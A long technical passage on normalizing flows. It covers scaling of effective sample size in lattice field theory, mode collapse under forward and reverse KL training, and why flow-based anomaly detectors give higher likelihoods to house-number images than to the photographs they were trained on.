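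ESS(V) = ESS(V₀)^(V/V₀)

Here V and V₀ are the numbers of sites in the larger and smaller lattices. An ESS of 0.9 falls to 0.35 on a lattice ten times as large and to 0.00003 on one a hundred times as large.

The formula does not apply when the extra sites come from a finer grid over the same physical region, because these sites are not independent of the old ones. By the same reasoning, raising the resolution of a photograph need not add error the way joining several unrelated photographs would. The formula also provides no comparison between flows and sets no limit on how good a retrained flow can be. Abbott and colleagues conclude that flow-based methods are a family of algorithms with different scaling properties, and that only experiments can show which work at a given size.

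Training choices alone can change the apparent scaling law. On a 10×10 lattice, the same researchers trained one architecture in two ways, by lowering the learning rate in stages or by enlarging the batches of samples. Enlarging the batches took about 1/110 as much training as lowering the learning rate to reach an ESS of 0.2, but about 1/12 as much to reach 0.6. A plot of required training against system size would therefore depend on the target ESS.

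Measured acceptance rates can also be better than the formula predicts. Komijani and Marinkovic trained a flow with about 3,400 parameters on lattices from 8×8 to 64×64. In most cases, the variance of its log-weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of sites. But on the larger lattices, the logarithm of the acceptance rate fell more slowly than the formula implies, sometimes scaling more like the square root of the number of sites. They note that the log-weights were not exactly Gaussian and that their lattices may have been too small to show the final trend.

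Some methods avoid the exponential loss by using more computation or by giving the flow an easier task. Stochastic flows insert random Monte Carlo steps between the invertible layers. In *Scaling of Stochastic Normalizing Flows in SU(3) lattice gauge theory* (2024), the number of steps needed for a fixed ESS grew in proportion to the number of sites. Each step also processes more sites in a larger system, so the total computation grows roughly with the square of the system size rather than exponentially.

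Abbott, Boyda and colleagues (2026), in *Variance reduction in lattice QCD observables via normalizing flows*, used flows to map between two nearly identical distributions, where the ESS stays close to 1. This reduced the variance in measurements of how quantities respond to a small change in the action by factors of 10 to 60. The improvement was about the same at every volume, up to a lattice of 16³×32 sites, which has about 4.2 million dimensions (four links per site and eight numbers per link). The flow worked because it had to learn only a slight change, whereas a detector that starts from a Gaussian has the harder task of learning the whole distribution.

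### Forward and reverse KL divergence

How a flow distributes its errors depends on the training objective. The forward KL divergence averages over the true distribution:

KL(p‖q) = average over p of [log p − log q]

Maximum likelihood minimizes this divergence, since only the average of log q depends on the flow.

The reverse KL divergence averages over the flow's samples:

KL(q‖p) = average over q of [log q − log p]

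On a lattice, −log p equals S + log Z, and the constant log Z does not affect training. Researchers can therefore generate samples from the flow, compute S for each, and adjust the weights without any data. This is the standard method in lattice field theory. Detector builders cannot use it because they have no formula for p.

The two objectives penalize different mistakes. The forward divergence weights log p − log q by p, so it is large when the flow gives almost no density to a region where p has substantial probability. The flow therefore has to cover everything p covers, even if it spreads some density over empty regions, which is called mass-covering behaviour. The reverse divergence weights log q − log p by q, so a region where the flow has almost no density contributes almost nothing, however much true probability it holds. Density in a region where p is tiny raises the reverse divergence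 substantially, because the flow's samples land there and log q − log p is large. The flow therefore tends to concentrate on some of the peaks of p, which is called mode-seeking behaviour.

To see the difference, let p be an even mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and 3, and let the model be a single Gaussian. The Gaussian that minimizes the forward KL has the same mean and variance as p, which are 0 and 1 + 3² = 10.

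| Location | True density | Forward-KL Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, x = 0 | 0.004 | 0.126 |
| Either peak, x = ±3 | 0.199 | 0.080 |

The model overstates the density at the midpoint by a factor of 28 and understates it at the peaks by a factor of 2.5. It therefore assigns a higher density to the near-empty midpoint than to the peaks, where data are most common. A detector with a 5% false positive rate would accept everything between about −4.6 and 4.6.

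A Gaussian of variance 1 on the right-hand peak has a forward divergence of 8.3 nats, much worse than the broad Gaussian's 0.46. Its reverse divergence is better, at 0.69 nats against 0.94. The value 0.69 is log 2, because the model's density inside its peak is twice the true density. This penalty for missing half of the distribution is log 2 in any number of dimensions, while the small errors described earlier add Dv/2, which is 5 nats for v = 0.01 and D = 1,000. In a large system, a flow can therefore lower the reverse divergence more by fitting one peak slightly better than by finding the other.

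### Mode collapse on the lattice

Mode collapse occurs when a trained flow gives almost no probability to one or more of the true peaks. The usual ESS, computed from the flow's own samples, cannot detect it. If a flow reproduces one of two equal peaks perfectly and never samples the other, all of its samples have equal weights, so the estimated ESS is 1. Detecting the missing peak requires samples from p. With properly normalized weights, the average of w² over q equals the average of w over p, so the ESS can also be estimated as 1 divided by the average weight of samples from p. A sample from p in the missing peak has a very large weight and brings this estimate close to zero.

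Vaitl, Nicoli and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients should stay on Path*, made both estimates for a quantum particle that can sit in either of two wells. They described the particle's path by its position at 8, 16, 32 or 64 moments, with one dimension per moment. They trained RealNVP flows with several versions of each objective and averaged the results over five runs. The table compares the standard reverse-KL method with one of their forward-KL methods.

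| Dimensions | Reverse KL, flow's samples | Reverse KL, true samples | Forward KL, flow's samples | Forward KL, true samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

In 8 dimensions, the reverse-KL flow scored almost perfectly on its own samples, but its score on true samples had dropped most of the way to zero. An improved way of estimating the reverse-KL gradient raised this score to 0.65, but it also fell to zero in 32 dimensions. The three versions of the forward-KL flow did much better up to 16 dimensions, where they scored between 0.59 and 0.99. In 64 dimensions, every method scored zero on true samples but at least 0.90 on its own.

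Vaitl and colleagues had no training data, so they estimated the forward divergence by reweighting samples from the flow. Their forward-KL failure in 64 dimensions therefore does not show that maximum likelihood drops peaks. Wang, Chi and Dinner (2025), in *Mitigating mode collapse in normalizing flows by annealing with an adaptive schedule*, point out that this version of the forward divergence can again miss regions where the flow has little density, because a flow that never reaches a peak has no samples there to reweight. They start with an easy target that overlaps the flow's initial distribution and gradually change it into the real one, slowing down whenever the ESS drops.

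In *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023) tested maximum likelihood on real samples from φ⁴ theory at κ = 0.5, where the two peaks lie far apart. They trained the forward-KL flow on 50 million configurations from a Markov chain, then measured coverage by averaging p/q over the flow's samples. This average should be 1, and it drops to about 0.5 when the samples miss half of the true probability.

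On a 16×8 lattice, an ordinary reverse-KL flow covered only one of the two peaks, with a coverage of about 0.5, while a reverse-KL flow with the symmetry between φ and −φ built in covered both. On a 64×8 lattice, which has 512 dimensions, both reverse-KL flows missed most of the distribution. The forward-KL flow, trained by maximum likelihood on representative data, kept both peaks and closely matched the Markov chain on both lattices. This is encouraging for detectors, which always have samples of normal inputs to train on. A detector that missed a common kind of normal input would raise constant false alarms on it unless the threshold were set so low that few anomalies fell below it.

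### A cosmology paper that describes the directions the other way round

In an appendix to *Learning the Universe*, Doeser and Jasche (2026) describe the two objectives the opposite way, writing that forward-KL objectives "tend to collapse onto high-density modes" and that the reverse divergence encourages full coverage. The two-peak calculation and the lattice experiments contradict this description, though the paper's formulas for both losses are standard. The paper's measurements do not depend on the description, and they are among the few direct checks of a flow's log-densities in tens of thousands of dimensions.

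The task was to infer the early universe's density field from a simulated, noisy map of today's matter. The field had 32×32×32 cells, or 32,768 dimensions. For one map, Doeser and Jasche drew 59,880 nearly independent samples of the possible early fields with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses gradients. They trained three Glow flows. The first was trained on random pairs of early and late fields, the second on the Monte Carlo samples with the forward loss, and the third on the same samples with the forward loss plus five times the reverse loss.

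All three flows reproduced the average field well. The flow trained on random pairs gave slightly too much variance. Training on the Monte Carlo samples reduced the discrepancy, and adding the reverse loss brought the variance closest to the reference. This fits the usual account, in which forward-KL training spreads density too widely and the reverse loss narrows it. But it is weak evidence about the effect of training direction. The true distribution was close to a single Gaussian peak, so the flows had no second mode to miss. No flow used the reverse loss alone, and that loss also gave the flow information about the target density that the samples did not contain.

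The flows were less accurate on log-densities. Doeser and Jasche compared the flow's density ratio for pairs of fields with the true ratio, in which the unknown constant cancels. The flows usually put the two fields in the right order, but their ratios were wrong by orders of magnitude. Errors that large can arise even when the fit in each cell is good. With v = 0.01, independent errors in 32,768 dimensions would add up to about 18 nats, a factor of more than ten million. The errors were larger on the Monte Carlo samples than on the flow's own, so checking only generated samples would have made the densities look more accurate than they were.

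Here more data did help the flow trained on random pairs, which was still improving at 262,144 examples. Doeser and Jasche estimate that it would need at least ten times as many to match the reference. Their flow had about 22 million parameters, compared with 240 in Qian's, so it had far more to learn from additional examples.

### Why some density remains between separated peaks

A flexible flow can do far better than the single Gaussian in the two-peak example, but it still has to connect the peaks because it is continuous and invertible. A large enough ball in latent space holds 99% of the Gaussian's probability. The ball is connected, meaning that a continuous path inside it joins any two of its points. The inverse flow maps the ball to a connected region of data space that holds 99% of the flow's probability. If this region covers parts of two separate peaks, it must also contain a bridge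 between them. In *Stochastic Path Sampler For Lattice Field Theory*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) name this limit as a cause of mode collapse in lattice flows, since a connected output cannot easily cover separate peaks.

The flow can make the density on the bridge low only through its volume term. In the two-peak example, an exact flow sends the midpoint x = 0 to the latent point z = 0, where the Gaussian density is highest, at 0.399. To bring this down to the true value of 0.004, the flow must shrink space there by a factor of 90, a volume term of −4.5. At the peaks, the volume term is only −0.47. If the peaks were at −6 and 6, the flow would have to shrink space at the midpoint by a factor of 66 million, a volume term of −18.

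This agrees with the proof by Draxler and colleagues that stacked affine coupling layers can approximate such mixtures, because the proof allows any number of layers, while a trained flow has a fixed number and its scales usually change smoothly from one input to the next. If the true density in the gap is exactly zero, no flow of this kind can match it everywhere. In more than one dimension, the bridge can also be so thin that samples rarely land on it, but the density along it can still be high.

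Physicists can avoid the problem when they know where the peaks are. With a Gaussian starting distribution and random pairing of starting points and training samples, Qian's flow failed numerically in some runs above the critical κ, so Qian gave the starting distribution two peaks along the lattice average of φ. *Analytic Bijections* instead adds a layer to reshape the same average. A detector builder could give the latent distribution one peak per class of normal input, but would first have to know the classes.

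Detectors are normally trained by maximum likelihood, so their flows are likely to put too much density in the gaps between kinds of normal input. The anomalies they are most likely to miss in those gaps are blends of two kinds. Training barely penalizes this excess density, as in the earlier example where 1% of the probability was misplaced. With peaks at −6 and 6, spreading that 1% evenly between −3 and 3 would make the density at the midpoint roughly 270,000 times too high.

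The detector would still flag the midpoint, where the density would be about 0.0017, well below the threshold of roughly 0.03 for a 5% false positive rate. Excess density causes a missed anomaly only when it raises the anomaly's density above the threshold, as it does for the single broad Gaussian.

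## Photographs and house numbers: why flows prefer the wrong images

The errors that build up in a lattice flow's log-densities are usually a few nats or tens of nats, and a detector can tolerate most of them. In 2018, researchers found a failure hundreds of times larger in flows trained on ordinary photographs. These flows gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles like those in their training data. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore have flagged the photographs and accepted the house numbers.

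### The discovery in 2018

In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed protecting a neural network with a second model that learns the density of the training inputs and rejects any input whose density is too low. By 2018, flows could compute exact likelihoods for images and generate convincing samples, so they seemed suitable for this task. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks. They then used it to score held-back CIFAR-10 photographs and images from SVHN, a set of house numbers in the same format. They repeated the test with 28×28 greyscale images, training on FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing and scoring MNIST's handwritten digits.

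| Training data | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, held back | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, held back | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, held back | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, held back | 1.262 |

Fewer bits per dimension mean a higher likelihood. The flow trained on photographs scored house numbers 1.075 bits per dimension lower than photographs, a difference of about 2,290 nats over 3,072 dimensions (1.075 × 3,072 × 0.693). The flow trained on clothing scored digits 1.125 bits per dimension lower than clothing, a difference of about 610 nats over 784 dimensions. The whole histogram of likelihoods had moved, so a few outliers could not explain these differences.

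Accumulated random error is far too small to explain the gap of 2,290 nats. If each dimension has an independent error of 0.1 nats, as in the lattice calculation, the total error in 3,072 dimensions is about 5.5 nats. The errors would have to be about 41 nats in every dimension to produce the gap. The gap is also a difference between two averages over thousands of test images, and independent errors would largely cancel in those averages. Overfitting is also too small to explain it, since training photographs scored only 0.078 bits per dimension better than held-back ones, or about 170 nats in total.

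Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same inversion in RealNVP and in two models not usually counted as flows: PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from those before it, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it. A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN and CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet, by a wide margin for SVHN and a modest one for CIFAR-10. Choi and Jang independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow at about the same time.

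The most extreme case was a uniform grey image. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 scored it at 0.589 bits per dimension, a log-likelihood about 6,100 nats above that of an average photograph. Images of random pixels scored 15.8, far worse than the 8 bits of a model that treats all 256 brightness levels as equally likely. A test that flags images with low likelihood would therefore catch the noise but miss the grey image.

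### Which pairs of datasets invert

Later studies measured how badly this affects a detector. Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) computed AUROCs for RealNVP and Glow. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested Glow again, along with ResFlow. ResFlow is a residual flow, in which each layer adds a correction to its whole input, limited so that the layer stays invertible. The table shows their results with plain likelihood as the score.

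| Training data | Anomalies | RealNVP, 2020 | Glow, 2020 | Glow, 2026 | ResFlow, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.081 | 0.026 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.129 | 0.016 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 | 0.736 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 | 0.514 | 0.635 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 | 0.741 | 0.582 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
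| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 |

Glow had an AUROC of 6.4% when trained on faces and 5.5% when trained on CIFAR-10. With an AUROC of 5.5%, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% can catch at most about 6% of the house numbers, barely more than the 5% it would catch by flagging images at random.

The inversion depends on which of the two datasets the flow is trained on. Flows trained on house numbers almost always give photographs a lower likelihood, and flows trained on digits do the same with clothing. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would therefore fix the first two rows and ruin the last two. With photographs and faces, detection is close to chance in either direction. On NotMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts, the two flows trained on clothing reached 0.72 and 0.80.

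Every replication has reproduced the SVHN failures. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, found them in Glows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and Kim and Yoon also found them with CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with more classes. The result for clothing against digits is less settled, because neither of the 2026 flows showed the inversion. Image preparation may be the reason, though Kim and Yoon did not test this. They enlarged the grey images to 32×32 and copied them into three colour channels, which changes what a flow can predict from neighbouring values.

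### Causes that the first experiments tested

Nalisnick and colleagues first split the log-likelihood into its two terms. The latent vectors of house numbers had slightly lower Gaussian densities than those of photographs, as detection requires. But the volume term was much higher for house numbers, which outweighed this difference. To test whether the volume term caused the inversion, they trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers only shift values and never scale them, so that the volume term is the same for every input. House numbers still received higher likelihoods, so the inversion can occur without a difference in the volume term, even though that term accounts for the excess in an ordinary Glow.

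They also trained five Glows from different starting weights and averaged the likelihoods. Averaging should have reduced errors peculiar to one network, but the gap barely changed. House numbers also scored better than photographs throughout training.

Their own explanation concerned the spread of pixel values. They approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the average image, which is nearly the same for both datasets. For the shift-only Glow, the expected advantage of SVHN then becomes

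½ [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²]

with a standard Gaussian as the latent distribution. The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the red, green and blue channels, summed over all pixels. The α's depend on the flow's weights, but their squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts inversion whatever the flow has learned. In the researchers' phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They confirmed one consequence, that pulling all pixel values toward mid-grey raises an image's likelihood.

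The approximation is crude, as they acknowledge. It also leaves out the derivatives of the networks that compute the shifts, and those networks hold most of what the flow has learned about images. For random images, the argument greatly underestimates the difference in score. SVHN's variance per pixel value is 0.011 lower than CIFAR-10's, and its score is 1.1 bits better. Uniform noise has a variance about 0.022 higher than CIFAR-10's, so by the same proportion it should score about 2 bits worse. The measured difference for ordinary Glow was 12.3 bits. Noise differs from a photograph mainly in that its neighbouring pixels are unrelated, and a variance computed one pixel at a time does not capture this.

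### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues based their explanation on those neighbouring pixels. A coupling layer produces a high likelihood when it accurately predicts the values it changes, because it can then scale up the small remaining errors, which raises the volume term. In RealNVP, such a layer often divides an image like a checkerboard, leaving the white squares unchanged and using them to predict the black ones, which the paper calls masked pixels.

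Each masked pixel has unmasked neighbours on every side, and neighbouring pixels in most images have similar colours. A network can therefore learn to predict a pixel from its surroundings without learning anything about dogs or trucks, and its predictions also work on other kinds of image. They are most accurate in areas of one colour, which are common in photographs of house numbers.

By a rough calculation, predicting each value about twice as precisely is enough to produce the gap. If prediction errors were Gaussian and the flow's estimate of their scale were always correct, the 3.464 bits per dimension for photographs would correspond to a typical error of 2.7 brightness levels out of 256, and the 2.389 bits for house numbers to an error of 1.3. Added up over the 3,072 values in an image, this difference makes the log-likelihood of house numbers 2,290 nats higher.

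To see whether real flows work this way, Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the shifts and scales inside a small RealNVP with two coupling layers, trained on images of clothing. When they fed it a handwritten digit, the shifts closely matched the masked pixels, although the training data contained no digits. The scales were largest in the background and in patches of one colour. Larger flows also contain layers that rearrange an image into several coarser copies and predict some copies from the others, which again means predicting pixels from their neighbours.

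The latent vectors support the same explanation. Averaging them over 40 draws of the dequantization noise reveals the edges of the original image, although they look like noise at first sight. Each latent coordinate also corresponds to a place in the image. The researchers took a flow trained on faces, encoded an image from another dataset, replaced the latent values for a 10×10 square in the middle with random ones and ran the flow backwards. Outside the square, the image came back almost intact, and inside it the flow generated part of a face. The flow had learned what faces look like, but this had little influence on the likelihood it assigned to an image without a face.

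The scores from 2018 also support this account. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs scored SVHN house numbers at 2.389 bits per dimension, only 0.33 bits worse than a Glow trained on SVHN. A flow can therefore learn most of what it needs to model SVHN from CIFAR-10.

In a related experiment, Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to SVHN images, left CIFAR-10 images unchanged and scored both with Glow. The AUROC rose from near zero to almost 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2.6 brightness levels. Noise that faint hardly changes how a house number looks, but it would raise the typical prediction error in the rough calculation from 1.3 levels to 2.9, just above the 2.7 for photographs. Kim and Yoon themselves interpret the result through entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The experiment helps diagnose the problem, but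 the method can't be used as a detector because it requires knowing in advance which images are anomalies.

### How layers pass information to one another

If neighbouring pixels were the only cause, hiding them would solve the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this with a horizontal mask, in which layers alternate between changing the bottom half of the image based on the top and changing the top based on the bottom. Most pixels then have no visible neighbours. They trained a three-layer flow of this kind on images of clothing and tested it on images of digits.

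The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, as expected. The second and third layers predicted their halves almost perfectly for both clothing and digits, even though no network trained only on clothing could work out the top of a handwritten digit from its bottom half. The researchers concluded that the first layer encodes information about the top half in small changes to the bottom half, and that the second layer decodes it. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

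A made-up three-pixel image shows how it can work. The top half has one pixel with value 3, and the bottom half has two neighbouring pixels, both with value 5.

1. The first layer changes the bottom half based on the top. It adds the top pixel's value to the second bottom pixel, so the bottom half becomes 5 and 8.
2. The second layer changes the top half based on the bottom. It subtracts the difference between the two bottom values, 8 − 5 = 3, so the top pixel becomes 0.

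The top coordinate now contains the first bottom pixel minus the second, whatever the original values were. This difference is close to zero wherever neighbouring pixels match, so the second layer can multiply it by a large factor and raise the volume term. The flow uses the similarity of the two pixels even though no layer predicted one from the other. This works on any smooth image, whether of a shirt or a digit.

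Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that ordinary checkerboard flows combine both mechanisms, but they demonstrated co-adaptation only with horizontal masks, where it is easy to see.

### Changing the masks and narrowing the networks

If these two mechanisms cause the inversion, obstructing them should weaken it. The researchers designed a third mask, the cycle mask, to make co-adaptation harder. It divides the image into quarters, and each layer changes one quarter based only on the previous quarter. Information about a quarter has to pass through the other three before it can help predict that quarter. The researchers trained RealNVPs of the same size with each mask.

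| Mask | Trained on FashionMNIST | Trained on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | MNIST higher | SVHN higher |
| Horizontal | MNIST higher on average, by less | SVHN higher on average, by less |
| Cycle | FashionMNIST higher on average | CelebA slightly lower than SVHN |

The second intervention kept the usual masks but restricted the networks that compute the shifts and scales. The researchers put a bottleneck in the middle of each network, which compresses the information to a few numbers and then expands it again. A network with a narrow bottleneck cannot copy its input pixel by pixel, so it has to rely on patterns typical of the training data. When the flow was trained on clothing, bottlenecks of 10 and 50 numbers gave clothing much higher likelihoods than digits. With 100, clothing still had higher likelihoods, but the two histograms overlapped more. Narrowing the bottleneck lowered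 the likelihood of digits and left that of clothing about the same. When a digit passed through the flow with a bottleneck of 10, the shifts and scales in its middle layers looked like items of clothing.

On faces, bottlenecks of 30, 80 and 150 numbers reduced SVHN's advantage but did not remove it. The results therefore support the mechanism more strongly than the remedy, since both interventions moved the likelihoods in the predicted direction on both datasets, but only the simpler grey images were ranked correctly. The paper presents these results as histograms, without AUROCs, so it is hard to judge how well the modified flows would detect unusual inputs.

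### Training against a second dataset

A flow might also fail because it lacks the capacity to tell photographs from house numbers. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. The objective to maximize was

average of log p(x) over the normal data − average of log p(x) over the anomalies with log p(x) > c

The cutoff c stops the flow from endlessly improving its training score by driving the density of the anomalies toward zero. For colour images, c was −100,000 nats, compared with about −7,400 for an average photograph in the 2018 experiment. The flow separated the two datasets cleanly in every pairing tested, including CIFAR-10 against SVHN and clothing against digits, whichever one it was trained to favour.

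A flow of ordinary size can therefore represent a density that ranks these images correctly, but maximum likelihood training doesn't lead to it. This fits the researchers' proof that two densities can agree at every training point while one of them is arbitrarily high at chosen anomalies. The training data alone don't determine how a flow ranks anomalies, so the experiments are needed to show how flows rank them in practice.

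The training did not generalize to other anomalies. After training that raised the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lowered that of CelebA, the flow gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. When it was trained against SVHN instead, it gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Someone building a detector this way would have to know roughly what the anomalies will look like, and density-based detectors were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. Training against a broad enough collection of anomalies may reduce the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained PixelCNN to lower the likelihood of a huge and varied set of small images. CIFAR-10 then had a higher likelihood than all the other benchmark datasets.

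### Partly trained flows

If flows learn generic image statistics, long training may not help a detector and may even harm it. Montazeran and Köthe compared Glows trained for the full 250 epochs (passes through the data) with copies saved earlier. They report results with likelihood as the score for only one pair, CIFAR-10 against the traffic signs of GTSRB. The AUROC was 0.631 after 50 epochs, which is poor, and 0.550 after full training, which is close to chance.

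Most of their evidence uses a different score, based on gradients. For each layer, they compute how steeply an image's log-likelihood changes with the layer's weights, which indicates how much a training step on that image would alter the layer. They compare each layer's result with its usual range for normal images, then combine these comparisons into one score. The table gives some of the AUROCs for single images.

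| Training data | Anomalies | Stopped early | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 10 epochs | CIFAR-10 | 0.977 | 0.924 |
| SVHN, 10 epochs | ImageNet | 0.983 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 epochs | SVHN | 0.865 | 0.819 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 epochs | CelebA | 0.541 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 epochs | ImageNet | 0.589 | 0.700 |
| ImageNet, 40 epochs | SVHN | 0.895 | 0.999 |

The partly trained flow did better on 16 of the 20 pairs of colour datasets, although in nine of those the difference was below 0.01. It did worse on three, including ImageNet against SVHN, where it did much worse. Montazeran and Köthe considered ten stopping points and report a different one for each training set, so part of the advantage may come from picking a favourable one. An engineer without examples of anomalies could not pick a stopping point this way.

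They suggest that flows learn colours and textures early in training, and that detection relies mostly on these low-level features. That agrees with the pixel-prediction account and explains why early stopping cannot fix the best-known failure. A flow that learns to predict neighbouring pixels early will also assign higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs early, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 throughout training.

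### Flows without coupling layers

Coupling layers cannot be the only cause. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, object that PixelCNN also assigns higher likelihood to the wrong images, although it has no coupling layers. PixelCNN does predict pixels from their neighbours, so this is stronger evidence against masks and co-adaptation as necessary causes than against local prediction. ResFlow is harder to explain by local prediction. It has no masks and does not divide its input into a part to predict and a part to predict from, yet its AUROC of 0.026 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the worst of the four flows compared above. The variational autoencoder is also hard to explain this way, because it does not predict pixels from their neighbours.

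To find what such models have in common, Osada and colleagues varied the complexity of CIFAR-10 photographs, averaging blocks of pixels to make them simpler and adding noise to make them more complex. They measured complexity by compressed file size and scored the images with five flows trained on the original photographs: Glow, the shift-only Glow, ResFlow, an earlier residual flow, and a flow that works with whole numbers. In all five, simpler images had latent vectors closer to the origin, which raises the Gaussian term in the four flows that have a Gaussian latent distribution. The volume term also rose in the three flows where it can vary. Simplicity therefore raises likelihood through different terms in different designs, and coupling layers are only one of several ways this happens.

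None of these studies tested a transformer flow such as TarFlow, whose likelihood scores are far better than Glow's. There is reason to expect inversion there too, because a transformer flow predicts each patch of an image from earlier patches, much as PixelCNN does with single pixels, and has the same training objective. Its better scores do not rule out inversion, since a flow that predicts fine detail more accurately in photographs may also do so in house numbers. A simple, direct test would be to train the flow on CIFAR-10, add the same noise used in training to both sets of test images, and compare their likelihoods.

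## When the density is known exactly and still ranks anomalies wrongly

A flow trained on photographs may assign higher density to images of house numbers than to images like those it was trained on, either because it has learned the wrong density or because the correct density is also higher for house numbers. It is hard to tell which from experiments on photographs, since nobody knows their true density. The density of a standard Gaussian is known exactly, so estimation error cannot explain why a threshold on it accepts some obvious anomalies.

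### Where the samples of a high-dimensional Gaussian lie

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32×32 colour image, has log-density −½r² − 2,823 at distance r from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but samples almost never fall near it. A sample's squared distance is a sum of 3,072 independent squares that average 1 each, so r² is close to 3,072 and r is close to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Nearly all samples lie in a thin shell between radius 53 and 58, where the log-density is about −4,359, or about 1,536 nats lower than at the origin.

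The reason is volume, which falls by a factor of 2³⁰⁷², or e²¹²⁹, when every distance in 3,072 dimensions is halved. At half its size, the shell has a radius of 27.7. The density there is e¹¹⁵² times higher, but the volume is e²¹²⁹ times smaller, so the small shell holds only about e⁻⁹⁷⁷ times as much probability as the large one.

Information theorists call the region that holds nearly all the samples the typical set. The definition uses entropy, the average of −log p over the distribution, which is 4,359 nats here. A sequence of independent draws is typical if its average −log p is within a small tolerance of the entropy. *SCOPED* (2025), a method for detecting unusual inputs with diffusion models, applies this criterion to single high-dimensional inputs. For the standard Gaussian, −log p(x) equals the entropy exactly at radius √D, in the middle of the shell. An input can therefore be atypical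 because its density is too high or too low. The uniform grey image that scored about 6,100 nats above an average photograph in 2018, like the origin, has too high a density to be typical.

An input can also be typical by this definition and still look nothing like a sample. The vector whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 lies at radius √3,072, so its log-density is exactly average, but real samples never have identical coordinates.

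### Anomalies with half the spread

Suppose the anomalies come from a Gaussian with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate. They lie near radius 27.7, where the model's log-density averages −2,823 − 384 = −3,207. That is 1,152 nats higher than the average for the model's own samples. The log-densities have a standard deviation of 39 nats for normal inputs and 10 for anomalies, so the two groups never overlap in practice and the AUROC is zero.

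This inversion occurs even in one dimension, where the same detector has an AUROC of about 0.30, but it is far more severe in many dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, anomalies whose spread is only 1% smaller than normal reduce the AUROC to about 0.29.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain such inversions with an identity. For any data distribution Q and any model with density p_θ, adding and subtracting log q gives

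average over Q of log p_θ = −KL(Q‖P_θ) − H(Q)

where H is the entropy. Writing the same line for the normal data P and subtracting gives the gap between normal inputs and anomalies:

gap = KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

A detector needs this gap to be positive. In the Gaussian example the model is perfect, so KL(P‖P_θ) is zero and two parts remain.

- The KL divergence from the anomalies to the model is ½(0.25 − 1 + log 4) = 0.318 nats per coordinate, or +977 in total.
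- The entropy difference is log 0.5 = −0.693 nats per coordinate, or −2,129 in total.

The entropy difference and the KL divergence add up to −1,152. When the model is perfect, the KL divergence always favours the detector, but a large enough entropy difference outweighs it. Both numbers appeared earlier as exponents in the comparison of the two shells. The entropy difference measures how much less volume the anomalies occupy, and the KL divergence measures how little probability the model gives to that volume. A model can therefore give a group of anomalies a very high density but so little total probability that it never generates them.

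A negative average gap does not guarantee that most anomalies score higher than normal inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound how often they do using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. If anomalies score μ nats higher on average and the variances of the two sets of log-likelihoods add up to σ², a random anomaly outscores a random normal input with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In the example, this bound is 1 − 1,632/1,152², or 99.9%.

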